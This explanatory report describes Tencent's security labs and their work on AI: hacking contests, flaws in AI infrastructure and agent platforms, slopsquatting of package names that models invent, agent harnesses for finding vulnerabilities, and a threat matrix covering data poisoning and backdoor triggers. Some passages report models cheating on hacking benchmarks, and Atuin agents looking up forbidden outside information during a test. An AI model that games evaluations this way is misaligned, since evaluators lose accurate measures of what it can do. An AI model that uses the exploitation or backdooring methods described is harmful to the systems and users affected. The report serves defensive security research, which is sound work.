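GEEKCON has moved towards devices that act in the physical world. *Unveiling cyber secrets to fortify digital systems at GeekCon 2024* (Chng, 2024), published before the event, reported that the programme would examine whether airport X-ray machines catch every threat. The 2025 Shanghai edition included a contest for hacking drones and robots. Shipei Qu and Zikai Xu received an award for remotely hijacking robots through several previously unknown flaws, and a team from Gewu Lab remotely hijacked drones or made them crash. Another contestant took over the cameras of popular smart glasses without the wearer noticing.

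Xuangan Xiao, a senior researcher at GEEKCON, told Xinmin Weekly (2025) that anyone who hacks a robot's remote control could use the robot to attack people. Nobody can safely walk up to such a robot and unplug it, so Xiao wants manufacturers to add an emergency stop that makes it collapse on the spot. Like Keen's gamepad attack, these robot and drone attacks relied on software flaws, and they apparently did not try to fool a neural network. Qu and Xu also work for DARKNAVY, the organiser, which is a reason to treat the award with some caution.

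Language models came up mainly in a talk by Fengyu Liu of Fudan University, who showed how to automatically generate malicious prompts that exploit flaws in AI agents. The flaws were a familiar type, in which a program passes an outsider's input to a sensitive operation without checking it.

Tencent's contests came from Yunding Lab, its cloud-security team. In 2019 the lab and GeekPwn set 16 attack tasks on a realistic cloud system, at four levels of difficulty. The team 0ops won by solving nine, but none of the six finalists solved a task at the hardest level.

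In November 2025 Yunding Lab launched a hackathon for AI agents that carry out penetration tests (authorised break-ins to find weaknesses) without human help. The first edition drew 238 teams and 518 participants and ran for seven days and 14 stages, according to Xi'an Jiaotong University's *XJTU team claims second place globally in AI cybersecurity hackathon* (2025).

A second edition followed in April 2026, and Tencent Cloud's *Tsec-Hackathon* page gives a total of more than 800 teams for the two. The winners of the second had placed seventh in the first. Their system used one agent to manage, others to solve problems and another to watch without interfering. Bytex gave its agents no fixed roles and let them share their findings on a "blackboard". It was the only team to solve every task, at a cost of 7,692 yuan (roughly $1,100), but it came third, so the ranking must have counted something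 besides solved tasks.

This contest measured how well AI attacks other systems, whereas CAAD measured how well AI withstands attack.

### What a contest can measure

Kurakin and colleagues argue convincingly that researchers who test their own defences tend to overlook the attacks that beat them, while rival teams have every reason to look for those attacks. They consider a contest less conclusive than a mathematical proof but much closer to real security than a self-administered test. The organisers also required the 2017 entrants to publish their code, which gave the 2018 teams a better starting point.

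But CAAD's attackers did not know how the defences they faced worked. Sharma and colleagues note that the two best defences of 2017 failed once researchers attacked them with full knowledge of how they worked. The *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (2018), whose organisers included some from the 2017 contest, therefore let attack programs test a limited number of images on each defence and adapt. The older format is still in use. The *Technical Report on the CVPR 2026@AdvML Workshop Challenge* (2026) describes a contest on AI models for self-driving cars whose second phase again tested attacks on models the entrants could not see. The contest also required written reports, and the teams in third and seventh place lost their rankings for not submitting one.

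Live demonstrations are bad at measuring how often a system fails, because contestants choose the target, rehearse, and show only what works. They are better suited to flaws that can be exploited every time, since a single success proves that the flaw exists. GEEKCON's committee refuses to endorse verdicts on a product's security that rest on a single measure.

A large online contest can reveal weaknesses that a few attempts on stage would miss. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes a month-long contest that collected 1.8 million prompt injections against agents built on 22 language models. More than 60,000 succeeded, or about one in 30. If every attempt had the same chance, a contestant with ten tries on stage would fail about 70% of the time, and the audience might conclude that the agent was safe. Yet the attacks in a benchmark built from the contest data succeeded almost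 every time, so an agent can resist most attempts and still be vulnerable to someone who knows which ones work.

Slow failures are even harder to demonstrate in a contest. If a model gives a criminal slightly better advice over several weeks, a judge can't see it fail at any one moment.

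## What flaws have the labs found in AI software?

A trained neural network is a large set of numbers that needs ordinary software to load it, feed it inputs and act on its outputs. Engineers call this software AI infrastructure, and it has the same kinds of flaw as any other program. Tencent's teams have reported such flaws since 2017, first in the frameworks developers use to build models and more recently in the platforms that run AI agents. Attackers who exploit these flaws usually want to control the computer running the model, whereas those in the hacking contests mostly wanted the model to give a wrong answer.

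### Blade Team and TensorFlow

Dou (2017) reported in *Tencent Security Squad Finds Flaw in Google's AI Platform* that Blade Team had found a flaw in TensorFlow and sent Google the details. Yang Yong, whom Dou calls Blade's head, warned that hackers could take over applications built with the faulty code, steal the designers' work or invade users' privacy. He is presumably the Yong Yang who later started Zhuque's AI-Infra-Guard, which would be another link between the two teams.

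The TensorFlow project's security advisories credit "Blade Team of Tencent" with five flaws from 2018 in how the software reads files, including images, configuration files and saved models. One flaw meant that a doctored model file could make TensorFlow read memory outside the area it should have used, according to GitLab's *CVE-2018-7575* (2019). Another, in the handling of models for TensorFlow Lite, the version for phones and small devices, could let an attacker run code on the machine, according to *PYSEC-2019-208* (2019), an entry in the public vulnerability database OSV. Version 1.7.1 fixed both.

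Only the second of these comes close to what Yang described. A third flaw on the list, in the code that opens GIFs, seems useful only for crashing the program.

### Why a model file can carry code

The TensorFlow developers warn in their security policy that "TensorFlow models are programs", though people tend to think of models as data. A saved model contains a graph, which is a list of operations that TensorFlow carries out. Some operations read and write files, send data over the network or start other programs, with all the permissions of the person who started TensorFlow. Opening a stranger's model is therefore about as risky as running a stranger's program.

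Stored values alone can be dangerous, even if no one changes the graph. The policy gives the example of a graph that runs either a harmless branch or a harmful one depending on a stored value, so whoever supplies that value chooses which branch runs.

TensorFlow's developers therefore regard it as a vulnerability if a matrix multiplication lets someone run arbitrary code, but not if a model writes a file using the operation designed for that. Blade's findings were bugs of the first kind, which the developers will fix. Patches can't prevent the misuse of operations that work as designed, so the developers recommend running untrusted models in a sandbox, a closed-off environment from which a program can't reach the rest of the machine.

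Models saved by other software can carry code too. Python programs often store objects in a format that can make the computer call particular functions when it opens the file, so the code runs before anyone uses the model. Security advisories call this "deserialization of untrusted data", and the usual remedy is to load only plain numbers.

Tencent's own models had this kind of flaw. Its image generator, HunyuanDiT, did not properly check the files it loaded, so an attacker who got someone to open a malicious file could run code with full control of the machine, according to Zero Day Initiative's *Tencent HunyuanDiT model_resume Deserialization of Untrusted Data Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025). Zero Day Initiative, the security company Trend Micro's programme for collecting and reporting vulnerabilities, published matching advisories for HunyuanVideo and Hunyuan3D-1. It reported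 all three flaws to Tencent on 22 May 2025 and made them public on 1 December. Tencent has fixed them.

Seven years after Blade found flaws in how TensorFlow opens model files, outsiders found a related weakness in three Hunyuan releases. This suggests nobody with Blade's or Zhuque's experience had thoroughly checked the loading code before Tencent published it. It is weaker evidence about Hunyuan's language models, which the advisories do not cover. The mistake is common. In December 2025 Zero Day Initiative disclosed a similar flaw in Hugging Face's Transformers, one of the most widely used libraries for running models.

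Zhuque researcher kikayli reported a related flaw in Isaac Lab, NVIDIA's software for training robots in simulation. All versions before 2.2.1 mishandled a type of configuration file, which could allow code execution, data theft and tampering, according to NVIDIA's description in the GCVE vulnerability database (2025).

### Servers open to strangers

An inference server keeps a model loaded and answers requests over a network. Without authentication, anyone who can reach it can use it. TensorFlow's basic server accepts connections from anywhere, sends its messages unencrypted and runs any graph it receives. A graph can do almost anything a program can, so anyone who can connect to the server can take it over.

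TensorFlow's developers made this choice for speed and intended the server only for closed networks. They leave it to operators to isolate the network and run the server under an account with few permissions. A second program, ModelServer, also accepts connections from anyone by default, but it runs only the models its operator has installed, so a stranger can submit inputs but can't supply a graph. Input-handling bugs therefore matter more there. The flaw Blade found would probably have let a stranger crash such a server if it accepted GIFs.

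Zhuque has raised similar concerns about running the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek on one's own computer. It reported widespread vulnerabilities in popular tools and warned that attackers could steal users' data, use their computing power or take full control of their devices. The lab offers AI-Infra-Guard to find and fix the problems. In its summary of this work, it names no specific flaw or CVE number, so the work is harder to assess than its findings on agents.

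### Agent platforms

An agent platform lets a model run commands, read files and call other services. The platform must check whether each action is allowed. If it allows an action it should block, anyone who can influence the model may gain some of the platform's powers.

OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework that became very popular in early 2026, has a list of command-line programs it allows as safe. One is jq, which extracts information from structured data files. It can also read environment variables, the settings a computer passes to its programs, and operators often store passwords and access keys there. OpenClaw's developers had blocked one way of reading these variables but overlooked another built into jq.

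A command that OpenClaw treated as safe could therefore reveal the server's secrets. Tencent Zhuque Lab's examples are cloud access keys, code repository credentials and keys to paid AI models, which it says an attacker can use to get further into a company's systems. OSV's *GHSA-jccr-rrw2-vc8h* (2026) rates the flaw 7.7 out of 10. An attacker needed some access already, and could read secrets this way but not change anything. OpenClaw tightened the check in version 2026.3.28 and thanked a Zhuque researcher, nicky-cc. The flaw later received the number CVE-2026-41368.

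In all, Zhuque reports 18 flaws in OpenClaw, 10 of them high-risk, and says the project has fixed them. The lab found them with its Blue Team Bot by following one type of protection through the code rather than searching for each flaw separately. This makes sense after the jq case, because a developer who forgets one exception in a filter has probably forgotten others nearby.

Langflow, a tool for assembling AI agents and workflows from components, has an assistant that uses a language model to write new components on request. The assistant checks the code the model returns, but a flaw caused this check to run the code on the server. Anyone who could steer the model's answer could therefore make the server run commands, change files or reveal passwords.

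vuln.today's *CVE-2026-33873* (2026), which reproduces Langflow's advisory, gives the flaw a severity of 9.3 out of 10 and credits kexinoh of Zhuque Lab. The advisory itself is more measured about the danger. The attacker has to be able to use the assistant, which normally requires an account, and someone running Langflow alone on a laptop might only endanger themselves. On a shared or public server the risk is serious, and Langflow's default settings, which can log users in automatically, may make it worse.

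Version 1.9.0 fixed the problem, according to *CVE-2026-33873* in NVD, the US government's vulnerability database. The advisory also recommends that developers treat everything a model writes as untrusted and check code without running it. If the product has to run such code, it should ask for approval first and use a sandbox separate from the main server.

Zhuque describes this as a new risk common to agent frameworks. The basic mistake, running text from an untrusted source, is much older than language models. But developers who know not to run a stranger's code may not realise that a stranger can influence what their model writes.

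The repair protects the server and the data and keys stored on it, but the model can still write the same malicious code when someone asks for it. The fixes to TensorFlow and OpenClaw don't change what a model will write either. A company could patch every program around a model that still helps people build weapons, or run a very careful model on a server that anyone can take over.

### Credits from other companies

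NVIDIA has confirmed more reports from Tencent than any other company whose credits carry CVE numbers here. NVIDIA publishes the names of people who report flaws in its products, and several Tencent teams appear there:

| Team | Flaws credited by NVIDIA |
|---|---|
| Zhuque Lab | CVE-2023-31036, CVE-2024-0082, CVE-2024-0111, CVE-2024-0123, CVE-2024-0124, CVE-2024-0125, CVE-2024-53879, CVE-2025-23312, CVE-2025-23356 |
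| Xuanwu Lab | CVE-2025-33250, CVE-2026-24147, CVE-2026-24177 |
| Yunding Lab | CVE-2025-33247, CVE-2025-33248, CVE-2026-24141 |
| Blade Team | CVE-2021-1099, CVE-2021-1100 and others |
| "TencentAISec" | CVE-2025-23348, CVE-2025-23361, CVE-2025-33239, CVE-2025-33240, CVE-2025-33246, CVE-2025-33249 |

Zhuque shares two of its nine credits with outside researchers. It's unclear which team uses the name TencentAISec. NVIDIA's list of credits doesn't name the products, and the company makes graphics drivers as well as AI software, so some of these flaws may not be in AI systems. The last Zhuque entry is for the flaw in Isaac Lab.

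Google credits Tencent most clearly in its TensorFlow advisories, but those credits go to the Blade team and predate Zhuque. Zhuque Lab says Microsoft and Hugging Face have thanked it but gives no CVE numbers, so the evidence for those acknowledgements is much weaker than for NVIDIA's.

### A browser in the data centre

When a chatbot looks something up online, a browser on the company's servers often opens the page. Xuanwu's Li and Wang argue in *AI Web Crawler Security White Paper* that this makes the familiar risk of browser vulnerabilities much larger. A browser is a huge program that runs untrusted code, and Google fixed more than 1,600 vulnerabilities in Chrome between 2020 and 2025.

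On a personal computer, Chrome keeps this manageable by updating itself within days of a flaw becoming public and by confining the parts that handle web pages to a sandbox. An attacker who breaks into one of those parts still has to escape the sandbox. *Security for Agents*, from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, explains that the operating system limits what each part can do, most strictly for those that display pages.

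Li and Wang found that companies often lose both protections, updates and the sandbox, on their servers. Some teams hold back updates in case a new version displays pages differently. The containers companies use to run server software often don't grant the permissions Chrome's sandbox needs. Without those permissions the browser won't start, and the quickest fix is to switch the sandbox off.

A break-in also does more harm there. One browser may serve many users and several products, so an attacker can interfere with other people's requests. The browser may be on the same network as databases and internal services. Because a model reads what the browser fetches, an attacker who controls the browser can change the information the model uses in its answers.

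The researchers tested several AI products, which together have more than a billion users, and found that attackers could run code on the servers behind several of them. The white paper describes four cases without naming the companies. In three, the researchers took control of the server. The browsers in those three cases were Chrome versions 120 to 122. The latest stable version was 143 when Li and Wang ran their later performance tests. In the fourth case, the browser's sandbox seems to have been on, but the researchers could still reach an internal service of the cloud provider.

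Some companies had tried to limit which sites the browser could visit or which code it could run, but the researchers got round those limits. Other companies had overlooked one of their browsers. One product opened pages for its AI reader in an up-to-date browser but took screenshots with an old one. Another had an undocumented background crawler, which the researchers noticed only when it visited their test site three days later.

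Li and Wang first recommend removing browser features that a server doesn't need. About 16% of Chrome's high-severity flaws from 2023 to 2025 involved 3D graphics and the graphics processor, and about 23% involved the compiler that speeds up JavaScript. Turning both off would avoid nearly 40% of these flaws, though pages would run more slowly without the compiler. They also recommend keeping the sandbox on, cutting the browser off from internal networks, and starting a fresh browser for each task where possible.

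For attacks that get through anyway, Xuanwu offers SEChrome, an open-source layer around the browser. It monitors the browser's requests to the operating system, such as opening a file or starting a program, and blocks any that aren't on an approved list. It can use either of two Linux mechanisms. Seccomp does the checking inside the operating system's core and is fast, but needs special permissions. Ptrace works almost anywhere but has to pause the browser for each check. Xuanwu measured how much each slowed Chrome down:

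| Benchmark | Seccomp | Ptrace |
|---|---|---|
| Speedometer (general use) | 0.69% | 33.10% |
| MotionMark (graphics) | 0.05% | 23.72% |
| JetStream (JavaScript and similar code) | 1.82% | 11.31% |

Li and Wang report that SEChrome blocked every attack they tried using known flaws in old versions of Chrome. They describe five in detail. In one, a start-up setting had already disabled the vulnerable part, so SEChrome's monitoring played no role. In the other four, the attacker could still run harmless commands or read harmless files that were on the allowed list, but no others.

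These are good results, but the people who built SEChrome also chose the attacks. None of the five published tests involved an attacker who knew how SEChrome worked and tried to get round it. Li and Wang say it can also stop attacks that use zero-days, which is a reasonable inference from the design, since the monitor checks what the browser does and doesn't need to recognise the flaw. However, it would not stop an attacker inside the browser from altering a page's text before it reaches the model, because passing on text is normal browser behaviour. Nor would it stop a prompt injection in a page, which requires no software flaw.

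### Packages that coding agents choose

Coding agents create another opening for attackers, which Xuanwu calls "ghost dependencies". Modern programs rely on packages, ready-made code that developers download from public collections. When someone asks an agent to build a website, the agent chooses and installs the packages, often without anyone checking. Chen (2026), of Xuanwu Lab, found that the agent may choose an outdated version with known flaws, because old versions appear more often in its training data, or ask for a package that doesn't exist.

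An invented package name is dangerous because anyone can register it. Criminals have long registered misspellings of popular package names and waited for developers to make the same typos. Chen argues that models make this easier because each model tends to repeat the names it invents, so an attacker can predict them. This part of the problem was not new, and Park's *Slopsquatting*, a report for Trend Micro, also describes how attackers could register names that models make up.

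Chen tested a widely used coding model without naming it. For Python websites, the model almost always chose some components from 2023 or earlier. For more unusual requests, such as improving a site's visual effects, it invented package names up to 40% of the time. That was the highest rate Chen found, for a particular kind of request, and is not an average for coding agents.

Chen then tested both problems in practice. In a closed test environment, an agent built and deployed a website with an outdated component whose known flaw would have let an attacker steal information from the database. For the second test, Xuanwu registered a package name that the model often invented in a public collection, without uploading any working code. Excluding automatic copying between servers, the package was downloaded more than 500 times in 20 days, far more than an unused package normally gets and nearly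 a thousandth of the total for the real package. The researchers then deleted the contents but kept the name so that nobody could misuse it.

The experiment shows that people or programs do try to install an invented package. Agents may not have made all 500 downloads, since a human can copy a wrong name from a chatbot, and security companies also download new packages to inspect them. The experiment also covered only one package name.

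Xuanwu's remedy is a plugin called Atuin, named after the software-mapping system behind it. Ordinary security scans run after a developer has submitted code, by which time the agent may already have installed the package. Atuin checks the agent's choice against a database of packages and known flaws before installation. It can allow the choice, quietly replace it with a safe version or the correct name, prompt the agent to try again, or stop the installation. It covers Python, JavaScript, Go, Rust and PHP.

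Chen demonstrates the plugin on a few examples but does not measure how many bad choices it catches or how often it interferes with good ones. The quiet corrections are convenient but could confuse a developer whose program behaves differently with the new version.

Tencent offers the Atuin plugin free in CodeBuddy Code, its coding tool, which makes it one of the clearer cases of a security lab's AI research reaching a Tencent product. The plugin corrects the model's choices only after the model has made them, and an agent without it would repeat the same mistakes. Xuanwu plans to have the plugin give agents up-to-date documentation for the packages they use, so they make fewer mistakes.

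## How do the labs use AI to find vulnerabilities?

Xuanwu's Atuin plugin shares its name with a larger system of AI agents that hunt for vulnerabilities. Zhuque has a similar system, Blue Team Bot. In both, a language model reads and reasons, while ordinary software around it, called a harness, controls what the model sees, which tools it can use and when it tries again. Atuin's test results suggest that a good harness can make a model much more capable.

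### Blue Team Bot

Chinese security teams use "blue" for the attacking side, whereas English-speaking teams usually use it for the defenders. Tencent Zhuque Lab calls the same system "Red Teaming Bot" in its English list of articles.

Zhuque started building the bot in 2023 as a single agent with little software around it. By version 4.0, it had become a team of agents that can work without human direction. The lab doesn't explain how the agents divide the work, but there is outside evidence that coordination helps. PentesterLab (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic had 45 agents search 15 open-source projects for flaws. Agents that could coordinate found many flaws that agents working separately missed. Their findings overlapped surprisingly little, so coordination seems to change where agents look as well as how much they find.

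In April 2026, Tencent Zhuque Lab announced that the bot had found 33 zero-days, 17 of them critical or high-risk. More than half were the OpenClaw flaws described earlier, and the Langflow flaw was another. The rest include flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers. Two of these were in the Bluetooth code, which could release memory while another part of the kernel was still using it. An attacker could use this to crash the machine or possibly gain extra privileges on it. Zhuque found such flaws by combining the agents' reading of the code with fuzzing, an older technique that feeds a program semi-random inputs until something breaks.

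These 33 finds built up over at least six months, although the announcement describes them as recent and rapid. Tencent Zhuque Lab dates the publication of one of the Bluetooth flaws to 15 October 2025.

Zhuque says the developers of the affected software (the "upstream" projects) confirmed and acknowledged all 33, but elsewhere in the same article it says only that all 33 had entered disclosure or repair. Confirmation matters because language models also produce convincing reports of flaws that don't exist. OECD's *AI Tools Uncover Critical Linux and OpenClaw Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes invalid AI-written reports overwhelming bug bounty programmes, and Zhuque mentions that the cURL project closed its programme. Developers who have to write or approve a repair have good reason to check that the flaw is real.

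But upstream projects can only confirm the reports they receive. Zhuque doesn't say how many false alarms its experts threw out before reporting, or how much time this took them.

The lab also uses the bot in mock attacks on Tencent's own business systems. The lab says the bot has found many real vulnerabilities there and reduced the experts' manual work, but it gives no numbers and doesn't name the systems.

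Zhuque tested the bot on 104 public hacking challenges from the security company XBOW. It solved 102, and Zhuque says this beat the score of Shannon, a popular open-source tool for the same job. Zhuque doesn't report how many attempts the bot had or whether it could search the web for published solutions.

The second omission matters because models can cheat on such tests. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, examined 1,518 runs by 22 models on 23 hacking tasks. When the prompt didn't forbid cheating, 37.1% of the passing runs involved it, for example by looking up a published answer. The strictest warnings reduced cheating sharply but didn't end it. This doesn't show that Blue Team Bot cheated, but the flaws it found in real software are better evidence of its ability than its XBOW score, because zero-days have no published answers.

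### An 18-year-old flaw in Linux

A newer Zhuque system, Corvus AI, specialises in operating systems. The best-known flaw it has found is SCTPhantom, in the Linux code for a little-known network protocol. Linuxiac's *18-Year-Old Linux Kernel Vulnerability Enables Root Access and Container Escape* explains that a user with an ordinary account could use it to take full control of the machine. In some cases, an attacker could also escape from a container to the machine hosting it.

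According to Tencent Zhuque Lab's *SCTPhantom* (2026), the flaw dates from December 2007. The researchers found it on 12 July 2026 and reported it privately the same day, with a tested fix. The fix entered Linux's networking code on 24 July, and the Linux team announced the flaw on 4 August. Zhuque published its full account two days later, probably before many companies had updated their servers.

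People and agents shared the work. The investigation began with a research plan listing the parts of the protocol to examine. Corvus AI broke the plan into small tasks, such as reading code, generating test traffic and sorting crashes, and kept a record of what had failed.

Zhang (2026), who announced the flaw on a security mailing list on the lab's behalf, wrote that Corvus AI "assisted with" the analysis and testing. Zhuque says in its article list that Corvus AI "found" a second Linux flaw. It is therefore unclear how much the system can do without expert guidance.

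Tencent Zhuque Lab's *Security Advisories* lists 74 flaws in 23 products, including six high-severity Linux flaws published in August and September 2026. The list doesn't distinguish flaws found by AI agents from those found by people.

### What CyberGym asks of a system

Xuanwu tested Atuin on CyberGym, a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley. Its developers include Dawn Song, who also helped direct the 2018 GeekPwn contest. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CyberGym*, collected 1,507 real flaws in 188 open-source projects. All came from a Google service that continuously fuzzes such software, and the developers had already repaired them. In the standard version, Level 1, a task goes like this:

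1. The system receives the program's source code from before the repair and a short description of the flaw.
2. It writes an input meant to trigger the flaw. For a program that opens pictures, this might be a damaged picture file.
3. It tries the input on the old program, looks at the result and revises the input.
4. The benchmark runs the final input on both the old and the repaired program. The input counts only if it crashes the old one and not the repaired one.

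The repaired program is there to catch inputs that cause a crash through some other flaw.

At Level 0 the system gets no description and has to find a flaw on its own. Level 2 adds the location of the crash to what Level 1 provides, and Level 3 adds the repair. All the flaws are memory errors, mostly in C and C++ programs, so the benchmark doesn't cover many common weaknesses, such as those in websites.

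The tasks are hard even for experts, who take about five hours to reproduce a known flaw from a public report, according to a finding cited by Wang and colleagues. In their own 2025 tests, the best combinations of model and agent software solved only about 20% of the tasks.

### Atuin's score

Atuin has a manager agent that breaks a job into stages and assigns them to other agents with different skills. The manager records which ideas have failed and what evidence is missing. The agents keep to-do lists and follow written procedures modelled on how human experts work. The harness reminds them of the plan if they stall or stray from it.

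Tencent (2026) reported that Atuin, using the open-weight model GLM-5.1, solved 1,265 of 1,506 tasks (84.0%). Zhipu, the Chinese company behind GLM-5.1, also known as Z.ai, had tested the model with Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding tool, and got 68.7%.

Atuin had one run at each task. Xuanwu discarded and repeated 162 runs because of technical failures and 127 because an agent had looked up outside information, which the rules forbade. Atuin scored higher, 85.1%, in an earlier evaluation, but it had used feedback from the benchmark's server in a way the benchmark was not designed to allow. After discussing this with CyberGym's developers, Xuanwu replaced the feedback with an internal reviewer that checks whether a crash matches the description, and ran the evaluation again.

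In its first test, Xuanwu relied on instructions and a later check of the logs to prevent lookups. For a second test, described in Tencent's *Xuanwu Atuin AI on CyberGym* (2026), it blocked web searches and switched to a newer model, GLM-5.2. Atuin solved 1,278 of 1,507 tasks, or 84.8%. The better model could have hidden a small loss from blocking searches, but lookups that escaped the earlier check probably added little to the first score.

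### What the harness adds

With the same model, Atuin left 16.0% of tasks unsolved, about half of Claude Code's 31.3%. Tencent attributes the difference to Atuin's organisation, skills and controls.

The comparison isn't a controlled experiment, though. Zhipu ran one test and Tencent the other, and they may have given the model different amounts of time and computing power. A single Atuin run can involve several agents, several candidate inputs and rounds of review. Some of the gain may come from using more time and computing power on each task, and Tencent hasn't published the cost.

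Another Chinese security company got even more out of Zhipu's models. NSFOCUS reports 93.63% with GLM-5.2, nearly nine points above Atuin with the same model:

| Harness | Model | CyberGym Level 1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, tested by Zhipu | GLM-5.1 | 68.7% |
| Atuin | GLM-5.1 | 84.0% |
| Atuin | GLM-5.2 | 84.8% |
| NSFOCUS AI | GLM-5.2 | 93.63% |
| NSFOCUS AI | GLM-5.3 | 95.02% |

Other systems have also passed Atuin on the leaderboard. TrendAI's *Ranked First on CyberGym* lists the August 2026 standings, with TrendAI's own system first at 97.0%. The Chinese company Sangfor was second with 93.2%. Fudan University's Whitzard was third with 91.2%, a score that had put it second in mid-August, according to CGAIG's *Fudan Team Ranks Second Globally in Latest International AI Cybersecurity Benchmark* (2026). DARKNAVY, the company behind GEEKCON, was sixth with 90.8%. Atuin's best score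 would rank just above OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which was ninth with 84.5%, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which was twelfth with 83.8%.

TrendAI exaggerates the system's share of the improvement when it concludes that a better model is worth a few points and a better system 50. Its own system went through 60 rounds of development and drew on a library of past exploits covering more than 180 projects, so part of its 97% score may reflect preparation for this particular test. About 30% of its solutions didn't use a language model. Better models have also made a large difference. depthfirst's *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* notes that the best score was about 20% in June 2025 and that Anthropic's Mythos reached 83.1% in April 2026.

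depthfirst, a security company, also argues that Level 1 has stopped being informative at the top. Some of the remaining failures come from mismatches in the benchmark itself, so the difference between 90% and 95% may mean little. More importantly, Level 1 measures whether a system can reproduce a flaw that someone has already found and described. A successor from the same Berkeley group, which Shi, Rheem and colleagues (2026), in *CyberGym-E2E*, introduce, asks agents to find a flaw, prove it and repair it, and covers 920 flaws. Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026) also tests finding and repairing flaws, and its top score on 5 November was 80.36%.

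### Do the systems run on Hunyuan?

There is no public evidence that the labs use Tencent's own Hunyuan models to find vulnerabilities. Xuanwu used Zhipu's models in both of its reports on Atuin. Zhuque doesn't name the model behind Blue Team Bot or Corvus AI, and its articles on them never mention Hunyuan.

Xuanwu may have chosen the strongest open-weight model it could get. It ran its tests in July 2026, before Tencent released Hy4 in any form, so the limits Tencent put on Hy4's cybersecurity training data can't explain the choice.

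A Hunyuan model can do at least some of this work. BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* (2026) tested models as agents on 100 private exercises involving flaws in websites and similar services, without giving them the source code. Tencent's Hy4 Flash solved nine, and the leader, Claude Opus 5, solved 22. Hy4 Flash cost the least per solved exercise, at $1.24. The exercises are very different from CyberGym's, so we can't tell from them how Hunyuan would do inside Atuin.

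### What this means for safety testing

Before releasing a model, a developer may test whether it could help someone carry out serious cyberattacks. This requires eliciting the model's full ability, meaning as much as a skilled team could get out of it. A test with a simple harness can badly understate that ability.

Suppose a developer required extra safeguards for any model that scored above 75% on CyberGym. GLM-5.1 would need them if tested with Atuin but not if tested with Claude Code, although only the software around the model would differ.

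Zhuque makes the same point with figures it attributes to Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6 almost never developed a working attack on its own, but with a harness and human guidance it exploited a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system.

Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports an outside test of GLM-5.2, the model Atuin used for its second score, without Atuin. The model showed strong technical skill but did best on short, well-defined tasks. Atuin's manager and to-do lists are meant to keep agents on track through longer jobs, so a team with similar software might get further with the model than Irregular did.

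The problem is more serious for open-weight models, because a developer can't take the weights back when others build better harnesses. Zhipu reported that GLM-5.3 had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects (SC Media, *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities*, 2026). The company delayed the release of the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards (Axios, 2026), but those safeguards also have to hold against software that people write in the following years.

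This argument has limits, because reproducing a known crash is much easier than shutting down a hospital, and most criminals don't have a team like Xuanwu's. But money may not hold them back for long, since TrendAI spent only about $6,000 on AI models for its entire CyberGym effort.

Tencent is unusually well placed to test its own models this way because it employs the people who build such harnesses. Xuanwu published its results with GLM-5.2 15 days after those with GLM-5.1, which suggests changing the model inside Atuin is fairly easy. Xuanwu could presumably use a Hunyuan model too.

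## How have Tencent's threat models for AI changed since 2020?

Testing an AI system requires a threat model, which describes who might attack the system, how, and for what gain. Tencent's threat models for AI first covered people who trick, corrupt or steal neural networks, and the newest ones deal mostly with agents that follow the wrong instructions.

An earlier Tencent report treated AI mainly as a tool for defenders. Synced (2019) describes its twelve-box grid of jobs AI could do for a security team, arranged by three areas (networks, online content and network infrastructure) and four tasks (predicting, preventing, detecting and responding to attacks). Synced also mentions that criminals could use AI to automate hacking and searches for vulnerabilities, but the grid did not cover attacks on the AI itself.

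### The AI Threat Matrix

The AI Threat Matrix covers only those attacks. Wu, Fan, Zhang and nine colleagues wrote the English text, *AISecMatrix*. Six of the twelve were from Zhuque and six from Tencent AI Lab.

They borrowed the format from ATT&CK, a catalogue of break-ins to ordinary computer networks that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. ATT&CK separates what an attacker is trying to achieve at each step, such as getting in or stealing passwords, from the techniques for doing it. A defender can go through the catalogue and check whether anyone would notice each technique.

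Wu and colleagues arranged their 21 entries mainly by the life of a model, from the first software installation to the damage at the end:

| Stage | Entries |
|---|---|
| Setting up software and hardware | flaws in supporting software, break-ins to containers, hardware backdoors, supply-chain attacks |
| Collecting data | data poisoning, data backdoors |
| Training | recovering private data from training updates, sabotaged starting values, tampering with code, backdoors planted by a training service, attacks on shared training |
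| Deployment | recovering training data from the finished model, altering the model file |
| Use | adversarial examples in digital form, adversarial examples on physical objects, copying a model through its answers, overwriting its memory |
| Working out the design | repeated queries, spying on the computer that runs the model |
| Consequences | wrong predictions, leaked information |

In data poisoning, the attacker adds harmful examples to a model's training data. The aim may be to make the model perform badly at everything, or to make it fail only on one particular picture, which is harder to notice. Wu and colleagues cite research in which attackers who did not know the model's parameters succeeded half the time by poisoning 1% of the training data.

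To plant a backdoor in an image classifier, an attacker adds a small pattern, called a trigger, to some training pictures and changes their labels to one of the attacker's choosing. The trained model labels ordinary pictures correctly but gives the attacker's label to any picture that contains the trigger, so a company that tests the model only on ordinary pictures will not find the backdoor.

The attacker may also change the finished model directly instead of poisoning its training data. In one experiment that Wu and colleagues cite, researchers flipped 13 of a model's 93 million bits, and its accuracy at recognising images fell from 70% to 0.1%, about what random guessing would achieve. This takes far less effort than poisoning, but the attacker must already have access to the model file or the hardware.

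Some entries have little to do with machine learning. In June 2020 Microsoft warned that attackers had installed cryptocurrency-mining programs on clusters running Kubeflow, a tool for managing machine-learning jobs. Users had changed a default setting for convenience, which opened the control panel to the internet. The attackers wanted the clusters' computing power, not the models.

Wu and colleagues suggest defences for most entries, such as limiting how many queries a user can send to a model, but they set no standard test or pass mark. They concede four attacks have no mature defence. Tencent Tech's *What’s Inside Tencent’s AI Security Attack Matrix*, a summary of the launch announcement, explains that the team graded attacks as well established, still in research or only potential. The team spent six months on the matrix and drew on thousands of papers as well as real incidents.

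### Was it the first?

Tencent Zhuque Lab calls the matrix the "world's first systematic AI security threat framework". The English text is undated, but it mentions the Kubeflow warning, so Tencent finished it in June 2020 or later. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) introduced the most similar framework, the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, on 22 October 2020. It is also modelled on ATT&CK. Tencent was first only if it published before then, and only among frameworks of this type.

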